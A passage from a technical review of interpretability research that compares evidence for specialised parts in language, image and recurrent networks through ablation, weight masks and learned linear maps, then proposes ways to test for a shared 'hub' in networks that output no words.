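The graph still doesn't show what a cluster does, since a tightly connected group of neurons might serve every task the network performs. The researcher also has to choose how many groups to look for, which was 12 in the main experiments of *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. The same choice affects work on language models. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10, 15 or 20 modules and labelled them from the texts that activated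 them most. One of the 10 modules handled programming, but when the neurons were sorted into 20, it had split into several more specialised ones, such as code analysis and debugging. Both descriptions may be useful, but neither establishes how many parts the model has.

### Removing a part to see what fails

Removing units, or ablation, tests their function more directly. Suppose removing some units cuts a model's accuracy from 80% to 50% at arithmetic, but only from 95% to 93% at grammar. The units might serve arithmetic, or arithmetic might simply be easier to disrupt. Neuropsychologists, who face the same problem with brain injuries, look for a double dissociation. Here, that means removing one group of units harms arithmetic and spares grammar, while removing another group does the opposite. If arithmetic were just easier to disrupt, no removal would harm grammar and spare arithmetic.

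The results depend heavily on how the researcher picks the units to test. Many researchers pick the units that are most active during a task, but the network may not need all of them. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites an example from multilingual models, in which Le and Li intervened on neurons that were active mainly for one language. The neurons scored near zero on a measure of language-specific effects. A unit can also be necessary for a task without being specialised for it. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks. Removing neurons of that sort might well ruin arithmetic, even though they aren't specific to it.

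The value that replaces the unit's normal activity also matters. Zero is the simplest choice, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that units rarely have exactly zero activity in normal operation, so setting them to zero can disrupt a model regardless of what the units do. Inserting the activity from a different input avoids this problem. Ablation can also miss a part if another part can take over its work.

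Weight masks look for modules among the connections instead of the neurons. In the method of Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, the researcher freezes a trained network, chooses one of its tasks and learns a switch $b_i$ for every weight $w_i$:

$$w_i' = w_i\,b_i,\qquad b_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The mask can keep or remove a weight but can't change its size. Training rewards good performance on the chosen task and pushes every switch towards 0 unless the task needs that weight. The weights that survive are the candidate module. To check whether the module serves only that task, the researcher inverts the mask, which removes the module and keeps everything else. If it does, the remaining network should fail at the chosen task but still do the others.

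A mask can separate two functions that run through the same neuron, because a neuron has many weights and each task may use different ones. But learning millions of switches is itself a kind of training, so it might put together a subnetwork that can do the task even though the full network never uses it as a unit. Inverting the mask checks for this by removing the subnetwork, which should do little harm if the full network doesn't use it.

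### Language units, and the trouble with reasoning units

Brain researchers use a "localiser" to find the areas that process language. This is a short experiment that compares brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison on language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They fed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, recorded every unit at the output of every layer, and selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words. LLaMA-3-8B has 131,072 units across its layer outputs, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

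Removing those units badly impaired the models' language. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues with the lazy dog, but without the units it repeated the word "fool" over and over. Removing the same number of random units left the normal ending intact. Across ten models, removing even the top 0.125% of units had a large effect on tests of grammar and language understanding, while removing random units had almost none. The language units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

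This is only half of a double dissociation. A language model receives its arithmetic problems in words, and it can't process them without its language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they could not separate language from other abilities. An image-only model would not depend on language, but damage to its earliest visual layers would probably also prevent it from processing its inputs.

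They then tried two more localisers. One compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The other compared stories about a person who holds a false belief with similar stories about an out-of-date photograph or map, which don't involve anyone's mind. Removing the arithmetic units had the expected effect in three of the ten models, and removing the social units had it in four.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and five vision-language models with up to 90 billion parameters. They compared the effect of removing the 1% of units most active on each localiser with that of removing the least active 1% or a random 1%. Removing the most active units did not harm performance significantly more than the other removals on any benchmark, including two with questions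 about pictures. On one set of maths problems, removing the least active units did more harm than removing the most active ones. Removing units chosen by the arithmetic localiser also harmed performance on false-belief stories more than removing units chosen by the social localiser.

This result doesn't show that the models have no parts for maths or social reasoning. The social localiser consisted of ten stories of each type, and the maths localiser covered only addition and subtraction. The researchers also removed units by setting them to zero, and these units were single coordinates of the residual stream, which are a rather arbitrary choice. A coordinate doesn't apply its own non-linear function to its input as a feedforward neuron does, which is why the neuron is arguably a natural unit.

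Hanna and colleagues found and compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. A circuit is a small part of a model, generally no more than 5% of it, that can do a task when the rest is disabled. Half the tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar, and half concerned what people do with it, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits for the two groups had little in common, which looks like specialisation, but circuits for different grammar-like tasks also had little in common with one another, and no single "grammar part" was common to them all.

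A second measure from the same study gave a different result. When the researchers ran one task through another task's circuit, the circuits for linguistic form did better on other tasks of that kind than on reasoning or factual tasks. The circuits for reasoning and factual tasks likewise did better on other such tasks than on linguistic form. Two circuits can evidently do similar work while using mostly different connections, a similarity that counting shared connections would miss.

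### Four domains in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, have since found much clearer specialisation. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on the physical world and nine on social situations. They also chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how active they were.

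Each task consists of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as "The keys on the table…" and "The key on the table…". For each feedforward neuron $i$, the researchers computed

$$\text{attribution}_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $\mathcal L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the alternative one. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 2 higher for "keys" than for "key", and that each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.5. Its attribution is 1. Another neuron might change by 5, but if the answer doesn't depend on it, its attribution is 0. For every task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

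The average overlap in neurons (shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either set) was 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. A clustering method without access to the domain labels largely recovered the four domains. The researchers then ablated the neurons found for one task and measured accuracy on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they did not.

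| Neurons removed | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are double dissociations, and for language the result is very different from the collapse that AlKhamissi and colleagues saw. The replacement values may explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues replaced each removed neuron's activity with its activity on the other version of the problem being tested. Two versions of a sum differ only in a number, so a neuron that tracks singular and plural nouns would have nearly the same activity in both, and swapping them would change little even if the model couldn't do sums without that neuron. However, Han and colleagues report similar results with average values or zeros,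 which answers much of this concern.

Surface resemblance between tasks in the same domain could also explain the overlap. Social problems mention people and feelings, for example, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that specialisation for reasoning comes with the ability to reason. Some of the overlap also remained after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning between prompts.

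The parts share many neurons. If two language tasks have equally large sets of top neurons, an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 23% of them, so most of the top neurons for one task are not top neurons for the other. Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share many more neurons than chance predicts. "Specialised parts" therefore fits these results better than "modules" in the strict sense.

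A finer division within language seems less likely, at least for grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) report in their title, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, that subject-verb agreement, for example, relies on the same units as other kinds of agreement.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation protects a model from interference. If the same neurons handled grammar and physics, the two signals could interfere with each other when a sentence needed both, and learning more about one could overwrite what the model had learned about the other. Any network that has to learn several different skills could have the same problem, whether or not its input is text.

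### Older results from image and recurrent networks

Specialisation in image networks is an older finding. AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had layers split into two branches because it did not fit on one graphics processor. One branch learned mostly edge filters that ignored colour, while the other learned mostly colour filters. Voss and colleagues (2021) called this pattern "branch specialisation" and described it in other classifiers with branches. The designers of these networks created the branches, which then specialised during training.

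Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks with no built-in division of this kind to recognise both faces and objects. According to Han and colleagues, the networks separated by themselves into two subnetworks, one for each task. These networks did not process text, although people had chosen the categories they learned. Han and colleagues cite Csordás and co-authors as another sign that modules sometimes emerge without being designed.

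Yang and colleagues (2019) removed even that influence. They trained recurrent networks on many small tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, such as pointing towards a stimulus, pointing away from it or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The networks received strings of numbers and a signal for which task to do. Many developed clusters of neurons that were active for only some tasks. Whether clusters formed depended on the function each neuron applied to its input. They were clear in networks with softplus, a smooth function that turns negative inputs into values near zero, but did not form in networks with tanh, which squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1, although those networks learned the tasks too.

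For several years, the tanh networks served as an example of networks that do many tasks without specialised parts. In 2024, Driscoll and others suggested that the parts might exist but not correspond to individual neurons.

### Specialised directions

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested that idea on recurrent networks, image models and language models.

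Suppose a made-up network has two neurons, and one task uses a quantity $a$ while another uses $b$. If the neurons' activities are $a+b$ and $a-b$, removing either neuron harms both tasks, so a search for specialised neurons finds none. But half the sum of the activities is $a$, and half the difference is $b$. The quantity $a$ lies along the direction $(1,1)$ and $b$ along $(1,-1)$, which are at right angles, so rotating the coordinate axes gives each task its own axis.

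If the neurons instead carry $a+b$ and $b$, the directions are $(1,0)$ for $a$ and $(1,1)$ for $b$. These are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put both on separate axes. A linear map that stretches and tilts the space can still separate the tasks, because subtracting the second neuron from the first recovers $a$.

Saha and colleagues turn this into three tests of increasing flexibility. A matrix $T$ converts the network's activity $h$ into new coordinates and divides them into three blocks:

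$$z=Th=(z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{rest}}).$$

In the strictest test, $T$ may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons. The next test also allows rotations. The loosest allows any invertible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. All three tests leave a remainder for information that belongs to neither function, because forcing everything into two blocks would make the functions look more separate than they are.

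#### Recurrent networks

For the recurrent networks, which had 256 units each, the researchers trained $T$ so that a simple readout could give the right answers on task A from $z_A$ and on task B from $z_B$. They then set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back into ordinary activity and let the network continue running.

They scored the outcome with a double dissociation index:

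$$\text{DDI}=\max\Big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}})-\max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\;0\Big).$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the fall in accuracy on the task that an ablation is supposed to harm, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the collateral fall on the other task. The index uses the weaker of the two intended effects and the worse of the two side effects, so a strong result for one task can't offset a failure for the other.

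In one experiment, a tanh network received noisy evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus, with a signal for which of them to report. The average accuracies for ten such networks were:

| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended falls in accuracy are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger side effect from the smaller intended fall gives an index of $0.314-0.036\approx 0.28$ for these averages. Chance is 50% with two possible answers, so removing the motion block left the network almost unable to judge motion. Groups of neurons and rotated coordinates both scored near zero in these networks, and only the most flexible map separated the two functions.

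The researchers also tried the common shortcut of finding the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion or colour evidence. These directions predicted the evidence well, but removing one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks used a larger set of directions, and about 15 for each function captured most of the effect.

Removing the remainder harmed both judgements about equally, so it holds information that both tasks use or that other blocks duplicate. A shared hub would have this effect, but so would many other arrangements, and two tasks are too few to distinguish between them.

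Saha and colleagues next repeated Yang's experiment with 11 tasks. To see how specialised each neuron was, they compared how much its activity varied during two tasks:

$$\text{FTV}_i=\frac{\text{Var}_A(h_i)-\text{Var}_B(h_i)}{\text{Var}_A(h_i)+\text{Var}_B(h_i)}.$$

A neuron scored 1 if its activity varied only during task A, −1 if it varied only during task B, and 0 if it varied equally in both. Neurons with scores above 0.5 or below −0.5 counted as specialised. The two tasks were to point away from a stimulus and to report the stronger of two stimuli.

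| | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised neurons | 74% | 30% |
| DDI, neurons grouped by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI, rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DDI, invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The first two rows reproduce the old result, since the tanh network had no double dissociation at the level of neurons. Searching for a better grouping of neurons raised its score only to 0.08, while rotation raised it to 0.37. The network had specialised parts, but each was spread across many neurons.

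#### Could the method create the modules it finds?

A linear map with enough freedom might find a division in almost any network. The procedure favours good scores because it saves several versions of each map during training and keeps the one with the best preliminary dissociation score. It also starts the flexible maps from the solutions of the stricter ones. A small improvement from one level to the next would therefore mean little.

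The controls make it hard to explain the main results this way. Across the motion-and-colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained with the correct answers shuffled scored 0.010. Tasks that need the same machinery also stayed entangled, as they should, even after a search through flexible maps. When one task was the same as the other plus a memory delay, the best index from any flexible map was 0.052 in the softplus network and 0.000 in the tanh network. When the tasks shared their main computation but one also required attention to a cue, the figures were 0.048 and 0.002.

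#### Image and language models

For image models, the two functions were content (which objects are where) and style (texture, colours and the look of a painting). The researchers restyled each of 800 photographs to match each of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 training images. They trained $T$ to put images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in the other. The test set contained 100 new scenes in each of 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style.

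To score the style block, they found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in that block and counted how many shared its style. They then divided the average count by the average count of same-style neighbours in the content block. They scored content in the same way. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Model | Neurons: style / content | Rotation: style / content | Invertible map: style / content |
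|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (image transformer) | 1.1 / 1.0 | 7.2 / 2.6 | 16.1 / 5.3 |
| DINO ViT-Base (image transformer, no labels) | 1.7 / 1.4 | 5.1 / 2.3 | 14.0 / 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.3 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

DINO matters most for the question of language because it learned from pictures without labels or captions, so its content and style directions can't have come from English categories. The main exception was the ResNets, where even the most flexible map barely separated content from style. The two separated well in ConvNeXt, another convolutional family, so convolution alone doesn't explain the ResNet result.

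Further checks supported the division. The content block grouped pictures by shape when they combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the researchers shuffled the content and style labels before training, the ratios fell to about 1. They also tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits, where the exact content determines the digit's category, and it correctly found no division between the two.

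For language models, the two functions were syntax and meaning. The syntax block had to group sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different words, and the meaning block had to group paraphrases. The score is 0 if the right block finds matches no better than the wrong one, and approaches 1 as the wrong block stops finding any. In GPT-2 XL, groups of neurons scored 0.00 for both syntax and meaning. Rotation raised the scores to 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and the invertible map raised them to 0.95 and 0.79. Two smaller Pythia models gave broadly similar results.

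The evidence for specialised parts is weaker in the image and language models than in the recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and meaning, separate under ablation, but they ablated blocks only in the recurrent networks. In the image and language models, they tested whether similar inputs were close together. The results show that a linear map can separate the two kinds of information, mostly at the layer before the output, but not that later computations use them separately. Some of the maps also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, so they may have magnified differences that the network hardly uses. The researchers themselves describe the missing experiment, which is to remove the content block and see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

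### What happens to the earlier negative results

The finding most changes how to interpret the tanh networks. Researchers had looked for groups of neurons and correctly found none, but the networks still had separate parts. A failure to find specialised neurons therefore does not rule out specialised directions. Clustering the weights can also miss these directions because the nodes of its graph are neurons. Two functions spread across the same neurons would give a graph with no clear groups.

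The negative result from Jamaa and colleagues also looks less conclusive, because they removed single coordinates of the residual stream. Maths and social reasoning might each use a set of directions that combine many coordinates. Nobody has shown that they do, though, and the negative result may have another explanation. Han and colleagues got better results, perhaps only because they chose neurons by their effect on the answer and used thousands of example problems.

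Han's results seem to conflict with those of Saha, who found almost no separation at the level of neurons in language models, possibly because the two studies divided the tasks differently. Han and colleagues grouped grammar and word meaning in one domain and separated it from reasoning, while Saha and colleagues tried to separate grammar from meaning. Both results can hold if language as a whole has its own neurons and grammar and meaning share them. The studies also used models of very different sizes, so the difference in tasks is only one possible explanation.

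Some negative results still hold. Tasks that shared a computation did not separate under any of the maps, and ResNets did not show clear directions for content and style. Hanna's circuits also share few connections, even if they do similar work.

### Language and non-language networks compared

| Test | Language models | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering the weight graph | No result in the weight-graph studies above | Pruned networks were modular in Filan and colleagues |
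| Removing selected neurons or units | Large effects for language in AlKhamissi and colleagues; double dissociations among four domains in Han and colleagues; no selective effect for maths or social reasoning in Jamaa and colleagues | Double dissociation in softplus recurrent networks, none in tanh networks |
| Learning weight masks | Subnetworks for particular languages and for stored knowledge, as Hanna and colleagues recount | Modules in some networks, according to Han and colleagues |
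| Finding specialised directions | Syntax and meaning separable, without ablation | Content and style separable in most image models, without ablation; double dissociation in both kinds of recurrent network |

The clustering row doesn't allow a comparison. The mask row shows that researchers have found task-specific weights in both kinds of network, but they used different tasks and different standards for what counts as a module.

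The strongest ablation evidence outside language comes from small recurrent networks, where researchers could remove a part at every step and measure the exact effect on two tasks. The strongest evidence for language models is broader, covering 46 tasks and six large models. The recurrent networks were never given any words, so specialised parts can form without language. However, their designers trained them on 11 separate tasks and gave them an explicit signal for each one. A language model gets no such signal and learns everything from predicting text, so its specialisation is harder to trace to its designers' choices.

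Only the search for directions used much the same method on language models and image models. In both, it found little or no separation between groups of neurons and much more after a rotation. But separating content from style, two properties of a picture, is a more modest achievement than separating arithmetic from social reasoning. An image-only counterpart to Han's study would need a model trained on unlabelled pictures and a range of visual tasks to test it on, such as judging depth, following an outline and identifying an object. Researchers would then find the neurons or directions that matter for each task, remove them and test the model on the other tasks.

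## Testing for a shared hub in a model without words

The J-lens takes its directions from a model's vocabulary, so it can't be used as it is on a network that outputs no tokens. A researcher looking for a hub in an image encoder or a chess engine can replace words with another kind of output, or use tests that don't involve outputs. Nobody appears to have run the full set of tests on such a network, although two lines of work on vision transformers are relevant to some of them.

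### What to use in place of words

The mathematics carries over easily. If $u_k$ is the row of weights that turns a network's final state into a score for output $k$, and $J_\ell$ is the averaged Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the final layer, the lens vector for that output is

$$v_k = J_\ell^{\top} u_k.$$

In a language model, $k$ is a token, but in other models it could be a category of object, the colour of a pixel or a chess move, and this choice determines what the lens can detect.

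Class scores are the obvious substitute for word scores in an image classifier. Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra position that collects information from the patches for the final answer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the final classifier to this token's state at every layer and records where the correct class first scores highest. This is the logit lens with classes instead of words, so it has the same weakness in earlier layers, and it ignores the patches. An averaged Jacobian would fix both problems, but the lens could still only name classes. It might show "retriever" and "picket fence", but not that the fence hides half the dog or that the dog is three metres away. The classes also come from English nouns, so the labels could have created any hub the lens found. And a classifier has only one job, so a direction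 that changes its class scores may be used for nothing else.

Some image models learn by filling in hidden patches, which removes the labels but makes the averaging a problem. A direction for "dog" should darken a hidden patch when the dog is black and lighten it when the dog is white. If the effects on brightness are +3 and −3, the average is 0, and the lens misses a direction that mattered both times. Language models mostly escape this because the word "spider" is the same word in every text. One remedy is to average squares. Let $y$ be the output, $p$ a probe (a chosen mixture of the output's coordinates) and $g$ the gradient of $p^\top y$ with respect to the state $h_\ell$. Then the leading eigenvectors of

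$$C_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[g\,g^{\top}\right]$$

are the directions that move the output most, whichever way they move it. In the example the average square is 9.

*JLD* (2026) builds a lens of this type for image encoders, to measure how different two pictures look. The researchers trace output probes back to the patch states after the first block, for 100 unlabelled pictures, and keep the top 64 eigenvectors. Across 153 distortions of equal pixel size, movement along those 64 directions ranked the change in the encoder's output far better than movement of the whole state did. So a lens doesn't need a vocabulary, but without one its directions have no names. The first block is also very early for a hub, since the workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began more than a third of the way through. Testing for a hub would mean repeating the calculation in the middle layers and working out what each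 direction means from the pictures that activate it.

A chess network is closer to a language model here. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, scores moves from a fixed list of 1,858. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) explains that the network receives every board from the side of the player to move, so an entry in the list means the same thing for White and Black. Each move can therefore have its own lens vector, although the average should include only boards where that move is legal. Such a lens might show a reply that the network predicts two moves ahead. It would probably miss a weak king or a pinned piece, because these favour different moves on different boards and the effects would cancel in the average. *Policy Gradient Steering* suggests a way round this, because it derives its interventions from a goal instead of a single move. It rewards the network for solving puzzles about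 forks (one piece attacking two), pins or skewers. A gradient averaged over many fork puzzles might keep what they have in common even though the winning move varies.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why a language model's hub consists of words. The first is that a language model can only produce tokens, so a format close to its outputs is convenient. If so, a chess network's hub should consist largely of moves, and a lens built on moves should find it. The second is that a language model's inputs and outputs are the same kind of thing. If this is the reason, a network that fills in patches, which also has this property, should have a clearer hub than a classifier, which takes in pictures and outputs categories. If a hub has little to do with outputs, none of these lenses will show it properly.

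### The circularity problem

A lens built from outputs finds directions that affect outputs, whether or not the network has a hub. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, for a small enough nudge of a given size, $v_k$ is the direction that most raises the average score for output $k$. A classifier might recognise dogs through one narrow chain of units and share nothing between tasks. A lens would still pick out the directions along that chain, and exchanging "dog" for "cat" there would change the answer, so the classifier would seem to have a hub when it doesn't.

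There is a second way to see the problem. If a network's states $x$ followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $q(x)$ were the score for some output, a result known as Stein's lemma would give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla q(x)\right] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[q(x)\,(x-\mu)\right].$$

The left side is what the lens computes, and the right side gives the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression of the score on the state. A lens vector would then be the best linear predictor of the output, but this does not show how many computations read it. Gurnee and colleagues use this identity to motivate a version of their lens for words of several tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that real transformer states are far from normal, since a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The identity is therefore only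 a guide, but it is a reason not to treat success at predicting or changing outputs as evidence of sharing.

As one of several useful controls, Gurnee and colleagues applied a single random rotation to all their J-lens vectors, which keeps the vectors' lengths and the angles between them but changes how they line up with the network's weights. The attention heads that best relayed the real vectors did so much more strongly and faithfully than the heads that best relayed the rotated ones. This result rules out an explanation based only on the shape of the set. One could rotate the vectors for classes or moves in the same way. But the rotated vectors also lose their special effect on the output, so the control doesn't remove the circularity.

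Directions found without reference to outputs provide a stronger test. For questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as one that depends on China without naming it, the same researchers averaged the model's states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part for another concept's produced the answer that fit the new concept in 61% of trials, although that part usually held only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space. An image version could average a model's states over pictures of dogs in many settings and subtract the average for all animals. Ideally it would measure success on several tasks, because relying on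 a single output would bring back the original problem.

Sparse autoencoders also find directions without using outputs, but Gurnee and colleagues then sorted theirs by alignment with the J-space. For a wordless network, it would be better to first measure how widely later layers read every feature, see whether a small group stands out, and only then ask how that group relates to the output. A researcher would also need to set aside what Gurnee and colleagues call motor features, which are active just before the model outputs a particular word. They count a feature as motor if, in over 10% of its strongest activations, the next token is among the ten words the feature most favours. After they excluded these, at most about 15% of features in any layer aligned with the J-space. In a classifier, the share of motor features could be much larger, since everything it computes leads to the same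 list of classes.

Another option is to build the lens on one output and test it on a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela's single encoder feeds both a policy head, which scores moves, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. If vectors chosen for their effect on moves also changed the predicted result more than other directions with equally large effects on moves, selection for moves would not explain the difference. However, good moves and good results are correlated, so a model that predicts an object's category and its distance would provide a more independent pair of outputs.

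### Tests that need no lens

#### Breadth of reading

Many parts of a model must read from a representation for it to count as a hub, and a researcher can look for those parts in the weights. Gurnee and colleagues sorted Sonnet 4.5's features into six equal groups by their alignment with the J-space, then found the feature that most closely matched each feedforward neuron's input weights. By chance, each group would have contained the closest match for a sixth of the neurons. In the early part of the workspace band, the most aligned group contained it for up to 42% of neurons and the least aligned group for 6%. Researchers can do the same count in any network with feedforward layers, and they could group the features by a property other than alignment with a lens.

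How strongly later layers respond to a direction is a separate matter from how many of them respond. Suppose a network has $n$ later components that might read a direction, and $g_i$ is the gain of component $i$, meaning the size of its response relative to its response to a random direction. The participation ratio measures how evenly the gains are spread:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

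It is 1 if all the components respond equally and $1/n$ if only one responds. Here are three made-up directions, each with four possible readers:

| Direction | Gains | Average gain | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 11, 8 | 9.5 | 0.99 |
| B | 12, 1, 1, 1 | 3.75 | 0.38 |
| Random | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

For A, the gains add up to 38 and their squares to 366, so the ratio is $38^2/(4\times366)=1444/1464\approx0.99$. For B it is $15^2/(4\times147)=225/588\approx0.38$. A search for the largest single response would choose B, which has one strong response and three weak ones. A search for breadth alone would choose the random direction, to which no reader responds especially strongly. Only A looks like part of a hub, and only if its four readers do different jobs. Four attention heads that all collect evidence for "dog" would give a high ratio with no sharing between tasks.

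#### Removing and exchanging content

Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space from a model during fourteen tasks. They left in place the directions for the ten words the model was most likely to output next, so that a drop in performance would not just reflect a missing answer. To run a similar test on an image encoder, a researcher would freeze it and train simple readouts for several tasks, such as naming an object, marking its outline and estimating its distance. The researcher would then remove the candidate hub from the middle layers and compare the drop in performance with the drop caused by removing other directions that carry as much variance.

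If performance drops on all the jobs, the candidate might be a hub, or it might be something mundane that every layer depends on, such as the overall scale of the state. Exchanging content between inputs is more informative. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) presents a test that transplants a message from one input into the processing of another. The researchers choose the inputs so that the receiver's answer shows whether it ignored the message, relayed an answer from elsewhere or combined the message with its own information. They argue that accuracy and ablation can't distinguish relaying from combining.

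Suppose a vision network estimates an object's distance by dividing its real length by the angle it takes up in the picture. The first picture shows a 4-metre car that takes up 0.1 radians, giving 40 metres. The second shows a 10-centimetre toy car that takes up 0.2 radians, giving half a metre. Researchers then copy the supposed hub content from the second picture into the network's processing of the first. If the distance computation doesn't use that content, the answer stays at 40 metres. If the content is only a finished distance estimate being passed to the output, the answer becomes half a metre. If the content is in a shared hub, the computation should take "toy car" from it and the angle from the first picture, giving $0.1/0.1$, or one metre.

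*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* found all three outcomes in networks designed with a workspace. One network hardly used its workspace, one used it to relay information, and one used it to combine information. The last two differed only in their training data. In AFGW, a language model whose modules can communicate only through a learned workspace, a transplant led to the combined answer in 97% of cases. So a network designed with a hub may not use it as one, and what the network learns to do can depend on its training data.

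Chess researchers already use a related method called activation patching. The chess network Leela keeps a state for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each token. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses activation patching to study how Leela plans. This involves copying the states at particular squares from an altered board into the network's run on the original board and observing what changes. A hub test could copy a single state and check whether the preferred move and the predicted result both change as the altered board implies.

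#### Capacity

The method for counting active J-lens vectors also works with any other set of directions, including any features that many parts of the model read. In an image encoder, the count will depend on which patches one examines. Given a picture of eight objects, the encoder might represent each object at its own patches, so the count could be low at every patch even if the encoder holds a lot of information across the whole picture.

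A limit on capacity may also depend more on how much computation the items require than on how many there are. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to hold two unrelated concepts in mind while it copied a sentence, both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. At tokens where one appeared, the other did too with a probability of 0.46, against 0.53 in a shuffled comparison. When the model had to hold a concept in mind and work out a sum, the probability was 0.09, against 0.29. It is hard to see how to repeat this test with an image encoder, which takes no instructions. Because its task never varies, an image encoder also gives little opportunity to test selection. Recurrent networks that receive a signal for which task to do would be better subjects.

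#### Blended inputs

Gurnee and colleagues' blending test needs no lens. If $h(\alpha)$ is the state for a blend with a share $\alpha$ of concept A, its position on the line between the two pure states is

$$s(\alpha)=\frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

The width of the transition is how much $\alpha$ has to change for $s$ to go from 0.1 to 0.9. In Sonnet 4.5, this width shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% of the way through the layers.

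The choice of blend matters more for pictures than for words. A standard vision transformer computes its first patch vectors by a linear map of the pixels, so mixing the vectors of two pictures is the same as mixing the pictures. The result is a double exposure, and a network that represents both objects is correct. A series of images in which a dog gradually turns into a cat would be a better stimulus, because each image shows only one animal.

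A jump in a classifier proves little by itself, so it would help to follow several readouts at once. If the category jumps while the estimates of distance and outline change smoothly, the jump is probably specific to classification. If all of them jump, and the values of $\alpha$ where they jump vary together across pairs of pictures, a shared decision becomes more likely. The readouts could still be responding separately to the same feature of the image, so the researcher would have to force the decision one way and check whether the other readouts follow.

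### Vision transformers that reuse their layers

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) come close to testing for a common format, one part of a hub test. They compared the states of vision transformers at every pair of layers and found that depth falls into a few phases, with similar states within each phase. Different operations can lead to similar states, so they also asked whether the layers in a phase perform the same operations. They trained copies, called Raptors, that replace the full stack of separate layers with two to four blocks run repeatedly. A Raptor has to match the original's state at every layer as well as its output.

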